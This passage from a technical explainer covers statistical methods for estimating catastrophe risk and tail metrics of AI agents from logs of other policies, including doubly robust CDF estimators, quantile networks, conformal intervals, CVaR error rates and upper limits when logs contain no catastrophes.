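Surprisingly, the second row shows that even a perfect model barely changes the error in the estimated catastrophe probability, although it would cut the error in the estimated mean for a server without disasters from 4 percent to zero. The variance formula of Huang and colleagues explains why. A good model removes the noise from which actions the behavior policy happened to choose, but not the noise from what those actions led to. When disasters are rare, nearly all the noise is of the second kind.

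Over twenty decisions, a perfect model only lowers the standard error from 13 to about 4. Huang and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance than this estimator with a perfect model, in environments where each situation can occur at only one point in a run. On the server, the direct method gets below that limit because it pools deletions from all twenty steps. Their guarantee for the doubly robust estimator is weaker still, because it allows for the worst possible model and contains the largest single-step weight raised to the number of steps, which is 3.5 billion for this server.

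The correction can also cancel out accurate information in the model. Suppose an engineer supplies the right q from experience with other servers. If the log contains d deletions among its thousand decisions and no disasters, the corrected estimate is 0.6q × (1 − d/200). Since d is usually near 200, this is close to zero whatever q is. The direct method would have given 0.6q, which is 0.006 for the engineer's q.

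If d is 210, the estimate is slightly negative. Subtracting model predictions can also push F̂ above 1 or make it fall as t rises, which no CDF can do. Huang and colleagues repair the estimate by moving from the lowest return to the highest, replacing each value with the largest so far, and limiting the result to between 0 and 1. Raw values of 0.02, −0.01, 0.05, 0.04 and 1.03 become 0.02, 0.02, 0.05, 0.05 and 1. Except where it caps values at 1, the repair can only raise the curve, so when low returns are bad, it can only increase the estimated risk.

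*Doubly-Robust Estimation of Counterfactual Policy Mean Embeddings* (2025) takes a similar approach to single decisions, but describes the outcome distribution with kernels (functions that measure how similar two outcomes are) instead of a CDF.

### Tests on a cliff and a simulated patient

Huang and colleagues tested these estimators on two tasks with a limit of 200 steps per run. In both, the behavior policy mixed the target policy with a uniformly random one, and they varied the proportions.

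Cliffwalk is a grid of 4 by 12 cells. The agent crosses from one bottom corner to the other, with a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for stepping into the cliff between the corners. The experimenters added a 5 percent chance of slipping toward the cliff at every step. They also deliberately gave the model the wrong run length, 201 steps. They fitted the model on one half of each log and computed the correction on the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the two results, so that no run was used to correct a model fitted to it.

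The other task was a simulator of type 1 diabetes with six possible insulin doses. The score at each step was 1 for acceptable blood glucose, −1 for high and −2 for low. Because glucose is continuous, the model first had to sort it into bins, which added a second source of error.

On both tasks, the doubly robust estimator and a variant with self-normalized weights estimated the whole CDF, the mean and the CVaR of the worst quarter of runs with lower error than every form of pure reweighting. With very small logs, the direct method sometimes did best, as expected of an estimator with some bias and little variance.

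On Cliffwalk, the direct method accurately estimated the average cost of the lowest-cost runs but captured the dangerous high end of the cost distribution poorly. An evaluator who checked the model only against typical runs would have missed this error. The doubly robust estimators did well at both ends.

These results support adding a correction when runs are long and bad outcomes are fairly common. They provide little evidence about rare disasters, because a 5 percent chance of slipping at every step and a partly random behavior policy produce many falls in the log, and no step in the diabetes task scores below −2.

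### One network for every quantile

A table of frequencies does not work when situations are described by sensor readings or medical records. *Fitted* methods replace the table with a flexible function and repeatedly apply the Bellman equation to it. *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (2025) studies this approach for logs from a policy other than the one being evaluated. It allows returns to consist of several numbers, which would let an evaluator keep damage separate from task score.

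The 2026 method of Kuang and colleagues, DQPOPE, uses a neural network that takes a situation, an action and a level τ between 0 and 1, and outputs the τ-quantile of the return. At τ = 0.05 the output is the value at risk for the worst 5 percent. The log only has to contain single steps, each with a situation s, an action a, a score r and the next situation s′. The algorithm is as follows:

1. Start with any network and divide the logged steps into batches.
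2. For each step in the next batch, draw an action that π might take in s′ and a random level u between 0 and 1.
3. Ask the current network for the u-quantile of the return from there. Because u is random, the answer is a random draw from the predicted return distribution.
4. Multiply the draw by γ and add r. The sum, y, is one simulated return from s after action a.
5. Draw another random level τ for each step, and fit a new network whose τ-quantiles match the simulated returns.
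6. Repeat from step 2 with the new network and the next batch.

The fitting in step 5 uses the *check loss*. At τ = 0.05, the loss is 0.95 times the difference when the prediction is above y, and 0.05 times the difference when it is below. The average loss is therefore smallest when the prediction is the value with 5 percent of the returns below it. Earlier methods learned a fixed set of quantiles, perhaps 32, and had to build their simulated returns from those few values. DQPOPE avoids that approximation because its network can produce a quantile at any level.

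The algorithm uses no importance weights, so it doesn't multiply weights over a long run, and the behavior policy can be unknown. It instead assumes coverage, meaning that a network that fits well on the logged situations and actions must also fit reasonably well on those that π would produce. A constant in the error bound measures how far this assumption fails, but its value can't be determined from the log.

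Kuang and colleagues claim that learning the whole distribution this way takes no more data than learning the mean. Precisely, the error shrinks with the number of logged steps N at the rate

N^(−k/(2k + d)), ignoring logarithms,

where d is the number of inputs to the network and k measures how smooth the true quantile function is. This matches the best known rate for the mean alone. It is slow in either case: with ten inputs and k = 2, halving the error takes 128 times as much data. Under weaker assumptions their proof gives only half the exponent, and halving the error would take about 16,000 times as much.

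In the CartPole balancing task, the DQPOPE paper compared the estimated distribution with one from 1,000 fresh runs of the target policy. The error fell steadily as the log grew and was higher when a larger share of the logged actions was random. The other tests evaluated estimates of the mean. In a one-step task with heavy-tailed rewards, averaging 32 quantiles gave a mean squared error of 0.0009, compared with 0.0113 for a network trained to predict the mean directly. With normally distributed rewards, the errors were 0.0006 and 0.0038. On hospital records of sepsis patients, DQPOPE separated a trained treatment policy from random, high-dose and low-dose policies more clearly than the alternatives did, but nobody knows the true values of those policies.

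The heavy-tailed result gives limited reassurance about risk. Kuang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the check loss being less sensitive to outliers than a squared error. The test drew rewards from Student's t-distributions, which are symmetric, so giving extremes little weight does little harm to the estimate of the mean. Disasters occur in only one tail, and estimating their risk depends on the outliers there. Since τ is drawn uniformly, only one training draw in a thousand concerns the worst thousandth of returns.

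### What a small distribution error allows

The error ε in the theorem is the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the area between the true and estimated quantile functions. CVaR at level α is the area under the quantile function from 0 to α, divided by α, so the true and estimated CVaRs can differ by at most ε/α. If the estimate moves probability p from a catastrophic return of −100 to a return of 10, the area between the quantile functions is 110p, so with an error of ε the catastrophe probability can be wrong by ε/110.

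Suppose a method has learned the one-decision server perfectly, except that it leaves out disasters. It puts 40 percent of the new agent's returns at 6 and 60 percent at 10. Its Wasserstein error is 0.66, less than a tenth of the mean return.

| Quantity | Truth | Estimate | Largest error that ε = 0.66 allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.74 | 8.40 | 0.66 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | −6.7 | 6 | 13.2 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | −57.6 | 6 | 66 |
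| Catastrophe probability | 0.006 | 0 | 0.006 |

The estimate comes close to the limit for CVaR in both rows and reaches it for the other two quantities. A distribution that looks accurate as a whole can therefore miss the catastrophe completely. Ruling this out would require an ε well below 0.66. Scoring the catastrophe at −10,000 reduces the allowed error in its probability for the same ε, but a wider range of scores generally increases ε.

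The limit of ε/110 also depends on there being no returns between −100 and 6. If returns run continuously past the threshold for a catastrophe, a slight shift of the whole distribution can move many runs across it. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses an inequality that covers this case: the error in any probability F(t) is at most √(2hε), where h is the highest density of the true returns. If that density peaks at 5 percent of runs per point of score, h is 0.05, and an ε of 0.66 allows an error of up to 26 percentage points.

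A gap between possible returns causes trouble for DQPOPE's theorem, however, because the condition that Kuang and colleagues offer to justify their fast rate requires the density near every quantile to be neither zero nor unbounded. In the server example, the quantile function jumps from −100 to 6 at τ = 0.006, and the density between those values is zero. Their network computes a continuous function, so it must fill the jump with returns that never occur. They answer a related objection about smoothness by noting that people design reward functions and can make them continuous. That works for a score, but the loss of a database is still abrupt however it is scored.

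### More pessimism where data are thin

Since errors are largest in the tail, an evaluator might deliberately shade the tail estimates downward. Iwaki and Osogami (2026), in *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, work out how the error varies along the quantile function. After one application of the Bellman equation to N logged examples of an action, the standard error of the τ-quantile is at most

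√(τ(1 − τ)/N) / density at that quantile.

Few returns fall near an extreme quantile, so a small error in probability becomes a large error in the estimated quantile. For a normal distribution, the lowest achievable standard error is three times as large at the worst 1 percent as at the median, and 7.5 times as large at the worst 0.1 percent.

An earlier method called CODAC subtracts the same penalty from every quantile of an action's return. Iwaki and Osogami argue that this penalty is too large in the middle of the distribution, where the log is informative. The ideal penalty would follow the formula, but that contains the unknown density, so they train ten networks and subtract a multiple of the standard deviation of the ten estimates at each quantile. The penalty is large where the estimates differ widely, as they should in a thin tail.

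The test used one simulated inventory problem, with a log that mixed runs of a trained policy and a random one. Policies learned with the uneven penalty improved more steadily than those learned with CODAC, and ended with a better mean and CVaR for the worst tenth of runs. The experiment did not measure the accuracy of the risk estimates.

The penalties have two drawbacks for evaluation. They accumulate, because each step's estimate includes the penalties from all later steps. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 point on every quantile in every situation lowers the final estimate by 100 points. More seriously, disagreement among networks is a poor indicator of unseen danger. If the log contains no disasters, all ten networks can predict that none will occur, and the penalty will be small even where one is possible.

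### Intervals for the next return

Gan and colleagues accept that the learned model may be wrong and measure its errors on data held back from training. They use *conformal prediction* to turn these errors into a *prediction interval*, a range that should contain the return of a new run with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent.

The procedure first fits a return distribution to one part of the log, using any method. For each situation in the other part, the log may end before the full return is known, so the procedure adds up the actual scores of the next k steps and draws the rest of the return at random from the model. The error is the distance between this pseudo-return and the model's mean prediction. The interval for a new situation is the mean prediction plus or minus the 90th percentile of these errors.

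Because the log comes from β, the method resamples the held-back segments with probabilities proportional to an importance weight, which corrects for the starting situation and for the k actions in the segment. Only k ratios are multiplied, however long the run is. The method repeats the resampling many times and combines the intervals to reduce the effect of chance.

For a 90 percent interval, the guaranteed coverage in a large log is at least

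0.90 − (average error of the weights)/2 − √(2 × h × γ^k × ε),

where h is again the highest density of the returns and ε is now the model's average worst-case Wasserstein error over situations. Raising k shrinks the last term, because real scores replace more of the model's guess, but makes the weights harder to estimate. The guarantee can be loose. With perfect weights, h = 0.1, γ = 0.8, k = 3 and ε = 0.5, it promises only 67 percent.

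Actual coverage was much better. In a simulated task with two situations and a modest difference between the policies, the 90 percent intervals contained the return 87 percent of the time for k = 1, 91 percent for k = 2 and 94 percent for k = 8, while their average width rose from 7.6 to 9.3 points. Intervals taken directly from the learned quantiles contained the return too rarely. The method also came close to 90 percent coverage on Mountain Car, a standard control task. Both policies in that test mixed the same trained policy with random actions, and the trained policy made up 30 percent of the behavior policy and 20 percent of the target policy.

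Correct coverage limits how often returns fall outside the interval, but not how far outside they fall. On the one-decision server, the predicted return for the new agent is 7.74, and 99.4 percent of its returns are within 2.26 of that. A 99 percent interval would run from about 5.5 to 10. Its coverage would be slightly higher than required, but it would not show that the remaining 0.6 percent of runs score −100. Measuring misses only on the low side would turn the lower end of the interval into a calibrated value at risk, which also doesn't show how far below it returns can fall.

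## What conditional value at risk costs to estimate

CVaR can also be written in terms of how far returns fall below the value at risk, q:

CVaR = q − E[(q − G)₊] / α,

where (q − G)₊ is the *shortfall*: the distance from q down to the return, or zero if the return is at least q. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, work through the identity for returns of 0, 0.5 and 1 with probabilities 0.04, 0.08 and 0.88. For the worst 10 percent, q is 0.5. Only the zero returns fall short of it, so the average shortfall is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, and CVaR is 0.5 − 0.02/0.1 = 0.3. Direct averaging agrees, since the worst 10 percent consists of 4 percent at 0 and 6 percent at 0.5.

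The identity turns a tail average into an average over all runs, which the evaluator can estimate from a log using importance weights. The evaluator doesn't need to know q in advance, because CVaR is the maximum of the right-hand side over all cutoffs b, reached at b = q. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.24 at b = 0.4, 0.30 at b = 0.5 and 0.28 at b = 0.6.

### Only the weights in the tail matter

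The reweighted estimate of CVaR is therefore the highest value, over all cutoffs b, of

b − (1/(αn)) × Σ wᵢ(b − Gᵢ)₊.

This is the same number as the CVaR of the weighted distribution F̂. Its error could come from the estimated cutoff or from the estimated shortfall, but the cutoff contributes little. In the example, F jumps from 0.04 to 0.12 at a return of 0.5, and small errors in these probabilities leave the 10 percent cutoff where it is. If the returns have a smooth distribution, the curve is flat at its peak, and a slightly wrong cutoff hardly changes the height. What remains is the error of an ordinary average:

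variance of the estimate ≈ Var(w × (q − G)₊) / (α²n),

with the variance on the right taken over runs of the behavior policy. The approximation fails when a jump in F ends exactly at α, for example when a catastrophe has a probability of exactly α, because several cutoffs then tie for the peak.

For the file server with one decision, q is 6 at both the 5 percent and the 1 percent level, and only disasters fall below it. A thousand logged decisions give these standard errors:

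| Quantity | True value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.74 | 0.55 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | −6.7 | 9.0 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | −57.6 | 45 |

A run that returns q or more has no shortfall, so its weight drops out of the formula. Suppose the new agent often compresses files, which the old agent hardly ever did. Those runs would have enormous weights and could ruin the estimate of the mean. As long as compressing never scores below 6, they would do no harm to the estimate of CVaR. (Self-normalizing lets the other weights back in, but again with little effect on this server.)

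Unfortunately, a cautious behavior policy tends to produce the opposite pattern, with the largest weights on the runs in the tail.

### How the error grows as the tail shrinks

In their 2022 paper, Huang and colleagues give a lower bound for the problem. If returns lie between 0 and D and the log is large enough, their theorem puts the worst-case average error of any estimator at no less than a constant times

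(D/α) × √(E(w²)/n).

This matches the margin from a confidence band for the CDF, apart from the constant. It would mean that no method can improve on that margin's dependence on α.

The bound can be checked against known results when both policies are the same, because every weight is then 1. In that case the bound becomes D/(α√n), but *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk* (Brown, 2007) and *Deviation inequalities for an estimator of the conditional value-at-risk* (Wang and Gao, 2010) prove guarantees for the ordinary estimator with error proportional to D/√(αn). The first expression is larger by a factor of 1/√α, which is 10 at α = 0.01 and 100 at α = 0.0001, so no fixed constant can reconcile the two as α shrinks.

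One might object that the two results concern different kinds of returns. As Thomas (2020) notes in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, Brown's inequality requires a continuous distribution, whereas the worst case of Huang and colleagues has only two possible returns. But *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives a guarantee for all bounded losses, continuous or not. For losses between 0 and 1, the main term in its limit on how far the estimate can understate the true tail loss C is

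√(2.4 × C × log(1/δ) / (αn)),

where δ sets the confidence level. Again α is inside the square root.

Chen (2026) explains why with a short argument in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*. If returns are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, CVaR can't be negative, so by the identity the average shortfall is at most αq, which is at most α. The shortfall also lies between 0 and 1, so its square is never larger than the shortfall, and its variance is therefore at most α too. With all weights equal to 1, the variance of the CVaR estimate is at most α/(α²n) = 1/(αn), and the standard error is at most 1/√(αn). Chen used this argument to analyze an algorithm that learns policies with a high CVaR. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, had obtained the same rate for that algorithm only by assuming that returns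 have a density bounded away from zero, which rules out an isolated catastrophic score.

The mistake is in the proof of the lower bound, which compares two worlds that are hard to tell apart from data but have different CVaRs. The worst outcome has probability α in one world and α − δ in the other (δ is now a small difference in probability), so the CVaRs differ by Dδ/α. The proof assumes that each run provides at most 4δ² of evidence for telling the worlds apart, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. That limit is correct for an event with probability near one half, and Huang and colleagues used such an event in an earlier proof in the same paper. For a rare event the divergence is much larger, about δ²/(2α). With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, the assumed limit is 0.0001 and the true value is 0.0015. Because the worlds are easier to distinguish than the proof assumes, δ must be smaller,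 and the bound for equal policies becomes of order D/√(αn). Wang and colleagues use a divergence of the right order in their own lower bound, which has the factor 1/√α.

The lower bound of Huang and colleagues therefore can't hold with one constant for all α. For a fixed α, it is still safe to conclude that the worst-case error shrinks no faster than √(E(w²)/n). The variance formula gives a more exact account of the role of α. Let v be the average weight of the worst fraction α of the target policy's runs. Then the standard error is at most about

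D × √(v / (αn)).

The next table compares this limit with the lower bound's expression, without its constant, for α = 0.01 and 10,000 logged runs. In the second row, the new agent empties a backup store in 1 percent of its runs, and the old agent did so in one run out of 10,000. Only these runs can end badly, and the weights of all other runs are close to 1.

| Log | Average tail weight v | E(w²) | D√(v/(αn)) | (D/α)√(E(w²)/n) |
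|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same policy | 1 | 1 | 0.1 D | D |
| Dangerous action rare in the log | 100 | 2 | D | 1.4 D |

The expression of Huang and colleagues is ten times too pessimistic in the first row and about right in the second, because there the log contains only one emptied backup store on average, and a single example is not enough to estimate an action's average result. So the 1/α in their theorem is realistic when the tail consists of actions that the behavior policy avoided, and too pessimistic when the weights are similar throughout.

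The guarantees behind the milder rule also contain a second term of order D/(αn), which is the larger of the two when αn is below 1. A log of 1,000 runs therefore doesn't support an estimate for the worst 0.01 percent, where αn is 0.1, even if the logging and target policies are the same. All of these results require a known range D, so losses with no upper limit need other methods.

### When CVaR is a rescaled mean

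A small error in CVaR is not much use if CVaR itself barely responds to the catastrophe. Bourigault and colleagues prove that if fewer than a fraction α of runs score below the best possible return m, then

CVaR = (E(G) − (1 − α) × m) / α.

The worst fraction α of runs contains every run that scored below m, plus enough runs that scored exactly m to make up the fraction. The remaining 1 − α of runs all score m. The mean return is therefore α × CVaR + (1 − α) × m, and solving for CVaR gives the formula. When α and m are fixed, CVaR adds no information beyond the mean.

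Suppose a policy returns 1 on every run, except for a catastrophe that returns 0 with probability 1 in 10,000. Its mean return is 0.9999, and its CVaR at the 1 percent level is (0.9999 − 0.99)/0.01 = 0.99. A policy that always returns 1 would have a CVaR of 1. A harmless policy that returns 0.99 in 1 run out of 100, and 1 otherwise, has the same mean and CVaR as the catastrophic one.

This also affects how evaluators should allocate a testing budget. Bourigault and colleagues compared ways of choosing which steps of a language-model workflow to query, some aimed at the mean and others at the tail. In workflows that reviewed answers about financial reports, the mean and CVaR coincided for the typical question. The plan aimed at the mean estimated CVaR clearly better in 15 of 16 settings, with no clear difference in the other, because a mean is easier to target when it doesn't depend on an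 unknown cutoff. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark on which the models failed more often, the plan aimed at the tail was clearly better in 23 of 24 settings that heavily penalized confident errors.

### Levels that can reveal a catastrophe

For returns of 0 and 1, the formula simplifies to CVaR = 1 − p/α if the catastrophe probability p is at most α. If p is larger, the whole tail consists of catastrophes and CVaR is 0. The table gives CVaR for p = 0.0001 and the standard error from 250,000 runs of the target policy itself.

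| Level α | CVaR | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.998 | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.002 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 0.02% | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| 0.005% | 0 | about 0 |

The catastrophe is easy to see in CVaR when α is between p and about ten times p. An α below p doesn't help, because CVaR is then 0 whether the catastrophe probability is twice α or a thousand times α. So despite its tiny standard error, the estimate in the last row shows only that the catastrophe probability is greater than α.

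In the first four rows, the standard error is a fifth of the distance between CVaR and 1. Lowering α magnifies the effect of the catastrophe and the noise equally, so the amount of data needed for a given relative precision depends on p, not α. A relative error of one fifth requires about 25 catastrophes, because the relative error of a count is roughly one over its square root. At p = 0.0001, 25 catastrophes take about 250,000 runs of the target policy. If the log comes from another policy, the required number of runs is 250,000 times the average weight of the catastrophic runs, or 750,000 if that weight is 3, as on the file server, and 25 million if it is 100.

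Giving the catastrophe a worse score has the same limitation. If the score were −1,000 instead of 0, CVaR at the 1 percent level would fall from 0.99 to about −9, which would be easy to notice. But the standard error and the catastrophe's effect on CVaR would both grow by a factor of about a thousand, so the evaluator would still need 25 catastrophes.

Real scores also vary for ordinary reasons. If a tenth of all runs scored 0.5 because of routine failures, CVaR at the 1 percent level would be 0.5 without the catastrophe and 0.495 with it. A slight difference in how two agents handle routine failures could easily hide that 0.005 drop. Choosing a level close to p avoids the problem but requires a rough idea of p beforehand. If the log records which runs contained the catastrophe, the evaluator can estimate p directly, with the same relative precision and without choosing a level.

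## Catastrophes that the logs rarely or never contain

To estimate a catastrophe probability from a log, the evaluator can use the same weighted average as for F(t), with a flag C that equals 1 for runs that contained the catastrophe and 0 for all others. This is difficult because very few runs, and sometimes none, have C = 1.

For example, an agent might manage a company's databases and have one risky command, which wipes a live table once in every 1,000 uses. Nothing else it does can cause this catastrophe. The old agent issues the command at most once per run, in 1 percent of runs, and the new agent would do so in 10 percent. The true probability of catastrophe is therefore 1 in 100,000 per run for the old agent and 1 in 10,000 for the new one. A run with the command has weight 10.

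A log of 100,000 runs contains about 1,000 uses of the command and, on average, one catastrophe. If there is exactly one, the estimate is 10/100,000, which is correct. But with a probability of 37 percent (0.99999 to the power of 100,000) there is none, and the estimate is zero. The estimated standard error is then also zero, because every term in the average is zero. An interval of two standard errors on either side of the estimate contains the true value in only about 63 percent of logs.

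### How many catastrophes an estimate needs

The square-root rule for the relative error of a count also holds for the weighted estimate if all catastrophic runs have the same weight w. Let p_β be the behavior policy's own catastrophe probability, so that the target policy's is p = w × p_β. By the variance formula for F̂(t), with the catastrophe in place of a low return, the variance of the estimate is w² × p_β × (1 − p_β)/n. Dividing the standard error by p cancels the weight:

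relative error = √((1 − p_β) / (n × p_β)) ≈ 1/√(expected number of logged catastrophes).

In the example, the relative error is 100 percent. Reducing it to 10 percent requires 100 catastrophes, or 10 million logged runs. *Safe Start* (Lam and Meesena, 2026) gives the same expression for a policy's own runs and notes that when p is tiny, the most likely estimate is zero.

With a standard error of 10 percent, the estimate is still more than 10 percent off in about one log in three. To be within 10 percent in 95 logs out of 100, the evaluator needs about 384 catastrophes by the usual normal approximation. The inequality that Lam and Meesena use, which holds for any distribution, requires 2,000.

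Unequal weights raise these numbers further. If nine out of ten logged catastrophes have weight 1 and the tenth has weight 91, the average weight is still 10, but reaching a relative error of 10 percent takes 829 catastrophes instead of 100.

The same pattern appears in simulations where the event is harmless. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) simulates a recommender whose target policy chooses among the ten best of 10,000 items. A log of 1,000 uniformly random recommendations includes one of those ten items once on average, and the estimates clustered at zero and one. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) uses a different construction, in which only episodes without a reset are informative. It plots the error against the expected number of informative episodes, and the curves for different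 settings nearly coincide. If there are no such episodes, the self-normalized estimate is zero divided by zero and needs a default value. The paper uses one half, which differs by a quarter from each of the two possible true values.

Douglas and colleagues also derive a probability above which logging an action is sure to reduce the mean squared error, compared with never logging it. For the risky command and 100,000 runs, this threshold is 1/(0.001 × 100,001), almost exactly the 1 percent rate at which the old agent issues the command. By this measure, the estimate from the log is no better than always estimating zero.

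This result is due as much to the use of mean squared error as to the log. Estimates of zero and 2 in 10,000 are equally far from the true probability of 1 in 10,000, but only the estimate of zero would make the new agent seem harmless. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies rare outputs of language models, therefore measures errors in orders of magnitude. On that scale, the estimate of 2 in 10,000 has an error of 0.3, and the estimate of zero has an infinite error.

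### Logs from a riskier policy

Evaluating the old agent from the new agent's log lowers the weight of a run with the command from 10 to 0.1. The table compares all four combinations for logs of 100,000 runs.

| Source of the log | Agent to evaluate | True probability | Expected catastrophes in the log | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | New agent | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 100% |
| New agent | New agent | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 32% |
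| New agent | Old agent | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 32% |
| Old agent | Old agent | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 100% |

The relative error depends only on which agent produced the log. The riskier agent's log gives a better estimate of the old agent's catastrophe probability than a log of the same number of runs by the old agent itself. The old agent would need a million runs to give an equally good estimate.

Hanna, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search*, tested this idea in a grid task where one action at the start ends the run with an unusually large reward. They adjusted the behavior policy to reduce the variance of the estimate. When the target policy rarely took that action, the adjusted policy took it more often and made the estimate more accurate. The adjustment could do little to improve the estimate when the target policy nearly always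 took the action.

For a single decision with a yes-or-no outcome, Douglas and colleagues work out the ideal log. It takes each action with a probability proportional to

π(action) × √(probability of the event after that action).

Suppose runs without the risky command also wipe a table, but only once in a million runs. The ideal log for evaluating the new agent would then contain the command in 78 percent of its runs. For the same accuracy, it would need about a sixth as many runs as a trial of the new agent.

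Douglas and colleagues study clicks on recommendations, and they count it as an added benefit that collecting the ideal log produces at least as many clicks as running the target policy. When the event is a catastrophe, the same property is a drawback. Collecting the ideal log here would wipe tables nearly eight times as often per run as running the new agent, and would wipe about a quarter more tables in total for the same accuracy. This would make sense in a sandbox, but not on a live system. The evaluator must also know the outcome rates beforehand. Douglas and colleagues prove that, without any knowledge of these rates, running the target policy itself is the best choice in the worst case.

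### Rare actions and rare outcomes of common actions

A catastrophe can be rare because the agent rarely takes the dangerous action, or because the action rarely causes one. In each row of the next table, the old agent's catastrophe probability is 1 in 100,000.

| Old agent issues the command in | Catastrophes per command | Logged runs for 100 catastrophes | Deliberate uses of the command for 100 catastrophes |
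|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 100,000 | 1 in 1 | 10 million | 100 |
| 1 run in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 100,000 |
| every run | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 10 million |

Ordinary logs are equally uninformative in all three cases, but changing the policy helps only with rare actions. In the first row, a few trials in a sandbox would expose the danger. In the last row, every run already contains the command, so no other policy can produce more catastrophes per run by issuing it more often. Hanna and colleagues make the same point with a version of the Mountain Car control task in which the environment occasionally multiplies the rewards by 1,000 whatever the agent does. Changing the behavior policy can't reduce the resulting variance. An evaluator who controls the environment has more options, discussed later with samplers built to find failures.

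An outcome that looks like bad luck may depend on the situation. Suppose the command wipes a table only when the latest backup is broken, which happens in one run out of 1,000, and both agents can see the state of the backup. The old agent issues the command equally often whether or not the backup is broken. The new agent still issues it in 10 percent of runs overall, but always does so when the backup is broken, perhaps to repair it. Its catastrophe probability is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and the catastrophic runs have weight 100. An evaluator who multiplies the command's average failure rate by the new agent's average use of it would underestimate the risk tenfold. Reweighting with the action probabilities for each situation avoids this error, although the log still contains only one catastrophe on average.

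### What a log without catastrophes rules out

A log with no catastrophes puts an upper limit on the risk, and this limit summarizes the log better than an estimate of zero. If the behavior policy's catastrophe probability is p_β, the chance of no catastrophe in n independent runs is (1 − p_β)ⁿ, which is below about 5 percent when p_β is larger than 3/n. So p_β is at most 3/n with 95 percent confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication, for series of more than 30 patients.

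Importance weights extend the limit to the target policy. Its catastrophe probability is the average of w × C over runs of the behavior policy. If no possible run has a weight above W, that average is at most W × p_β, and therefore

catastrophe probability of π ≤ 3W/n.

In the example this is 3 × 10/100,000, or 3 in 10,000, which is three times the true value. The evaluator can get the same answer from the 1,000 uses of the command alone, since the other 99,000 runs add almost no information. With no catastrophe in those 1,000 uses, the risk per use is at most 3 in 1,000. The new agent issues the command in a tenth of its runs, so its risk per run is at most 3 in 10,000.

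For the file server with one decision, where W is 3, a clean log of 1,000 runs gives a limit of 0.9 percent, compared with 2.6 percent from the more general method described earlier.

If the log does contain catastrophes, the 3 rises to about 4.7 for one catastrophe and 6.3 for two. The limit stays valid when the weights differ, but it can be far too high because it treats every catastrophe as if it had the largest weight. W must be the largest weight that any run could have, not the largest in the log. This is a serious restriction for long runs, because the largest possible weight can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

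Suppose a company will approve the new agent only if the limit is at most 1 in 10,000. Meeting that requirement takes 300,000 runs of the old agent without a catastrophe. If the new agent's true probability of catastrophe is exactly 1 in 10,000, a log of this length contains no catastrophes only 5 percent of the time, as intended. If the true probability is 1 in 100,000, the log contains none 74 percent of the time, so the company would still reject the agent about a quarter of the time.

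The rule also assumes that the log would show any catastrophe that occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm and how long they followed patients before trusting a count of zero. An agent's log needs the same check, because a wiped table may go unnoticed until someone needs it, long after the run has ended. If the log records only one catastrophe in five, the limit for the new agent rises from 3 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000.

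### Replacing the upper limit with a prior

An upper limit should not be treated as an estimate, because a harm that the log never recorded would then get a probability of 3/n, while a harm recorded once would get 1/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* mentions a related difficulty in drug safety, where regulatory guidance calls for the rule of three and can make unobserved side effects look more frequent than they are.

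A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution for the unknown probability and updates it with the data. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that priors meant to express ignorance can give widely different estimates when the data contain no events. With a uniform prior on the risky command's risk per use, 1,000 uses without a catastrophe give the new agent an average catastrophe probability of 1 in 10,000. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives half that. Priors of the same family that put even more weight near 0 and 1 can bring the estimate arbitrarily close to zero.

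Winkler and colleagues recommend using real prior knowledge instead. In their example, 167 patients received a new X-ray contrast agent and none had a serious reaction. The old agent caused such a reaction in 15 of 10,000 patients. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent for the new agent, twelve times the old risk. A prior centered on the old risk, with a 95 percent chance that the new risk is at most five times as high, gives an updated average of 0.022 percent and a 95 percent upper limit of 0.11 percent.

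The clean record lowers the average risk almost sevenfold, which is a large change for so little evidence. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78 percent chance that none of the 167 patients had a reaction. The estimate falls so far because the prior puts about two thirds of its probability on risks below one in a million. The two judgments that Winkler and colleagues started from don't imply such optimism. An evaluator who uses a prior for an AI agent should therefore check how much probability it gives to negligible risks and report the result under several alternative priors.

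Their argument against routinely using the upper limit is stronger. A newborn tested positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results in the same screening program. Using the 3/n limit as the test's false-positive rate gives the child a 1.8 percent chance of having the disorder, while using an average based on expert knowledge gives 5.3 percent. The upper limit is meant to be cautious, but here it makes the danger look smaller, because a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result weaker evidence of the disorder.

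### Actions that the log never contains

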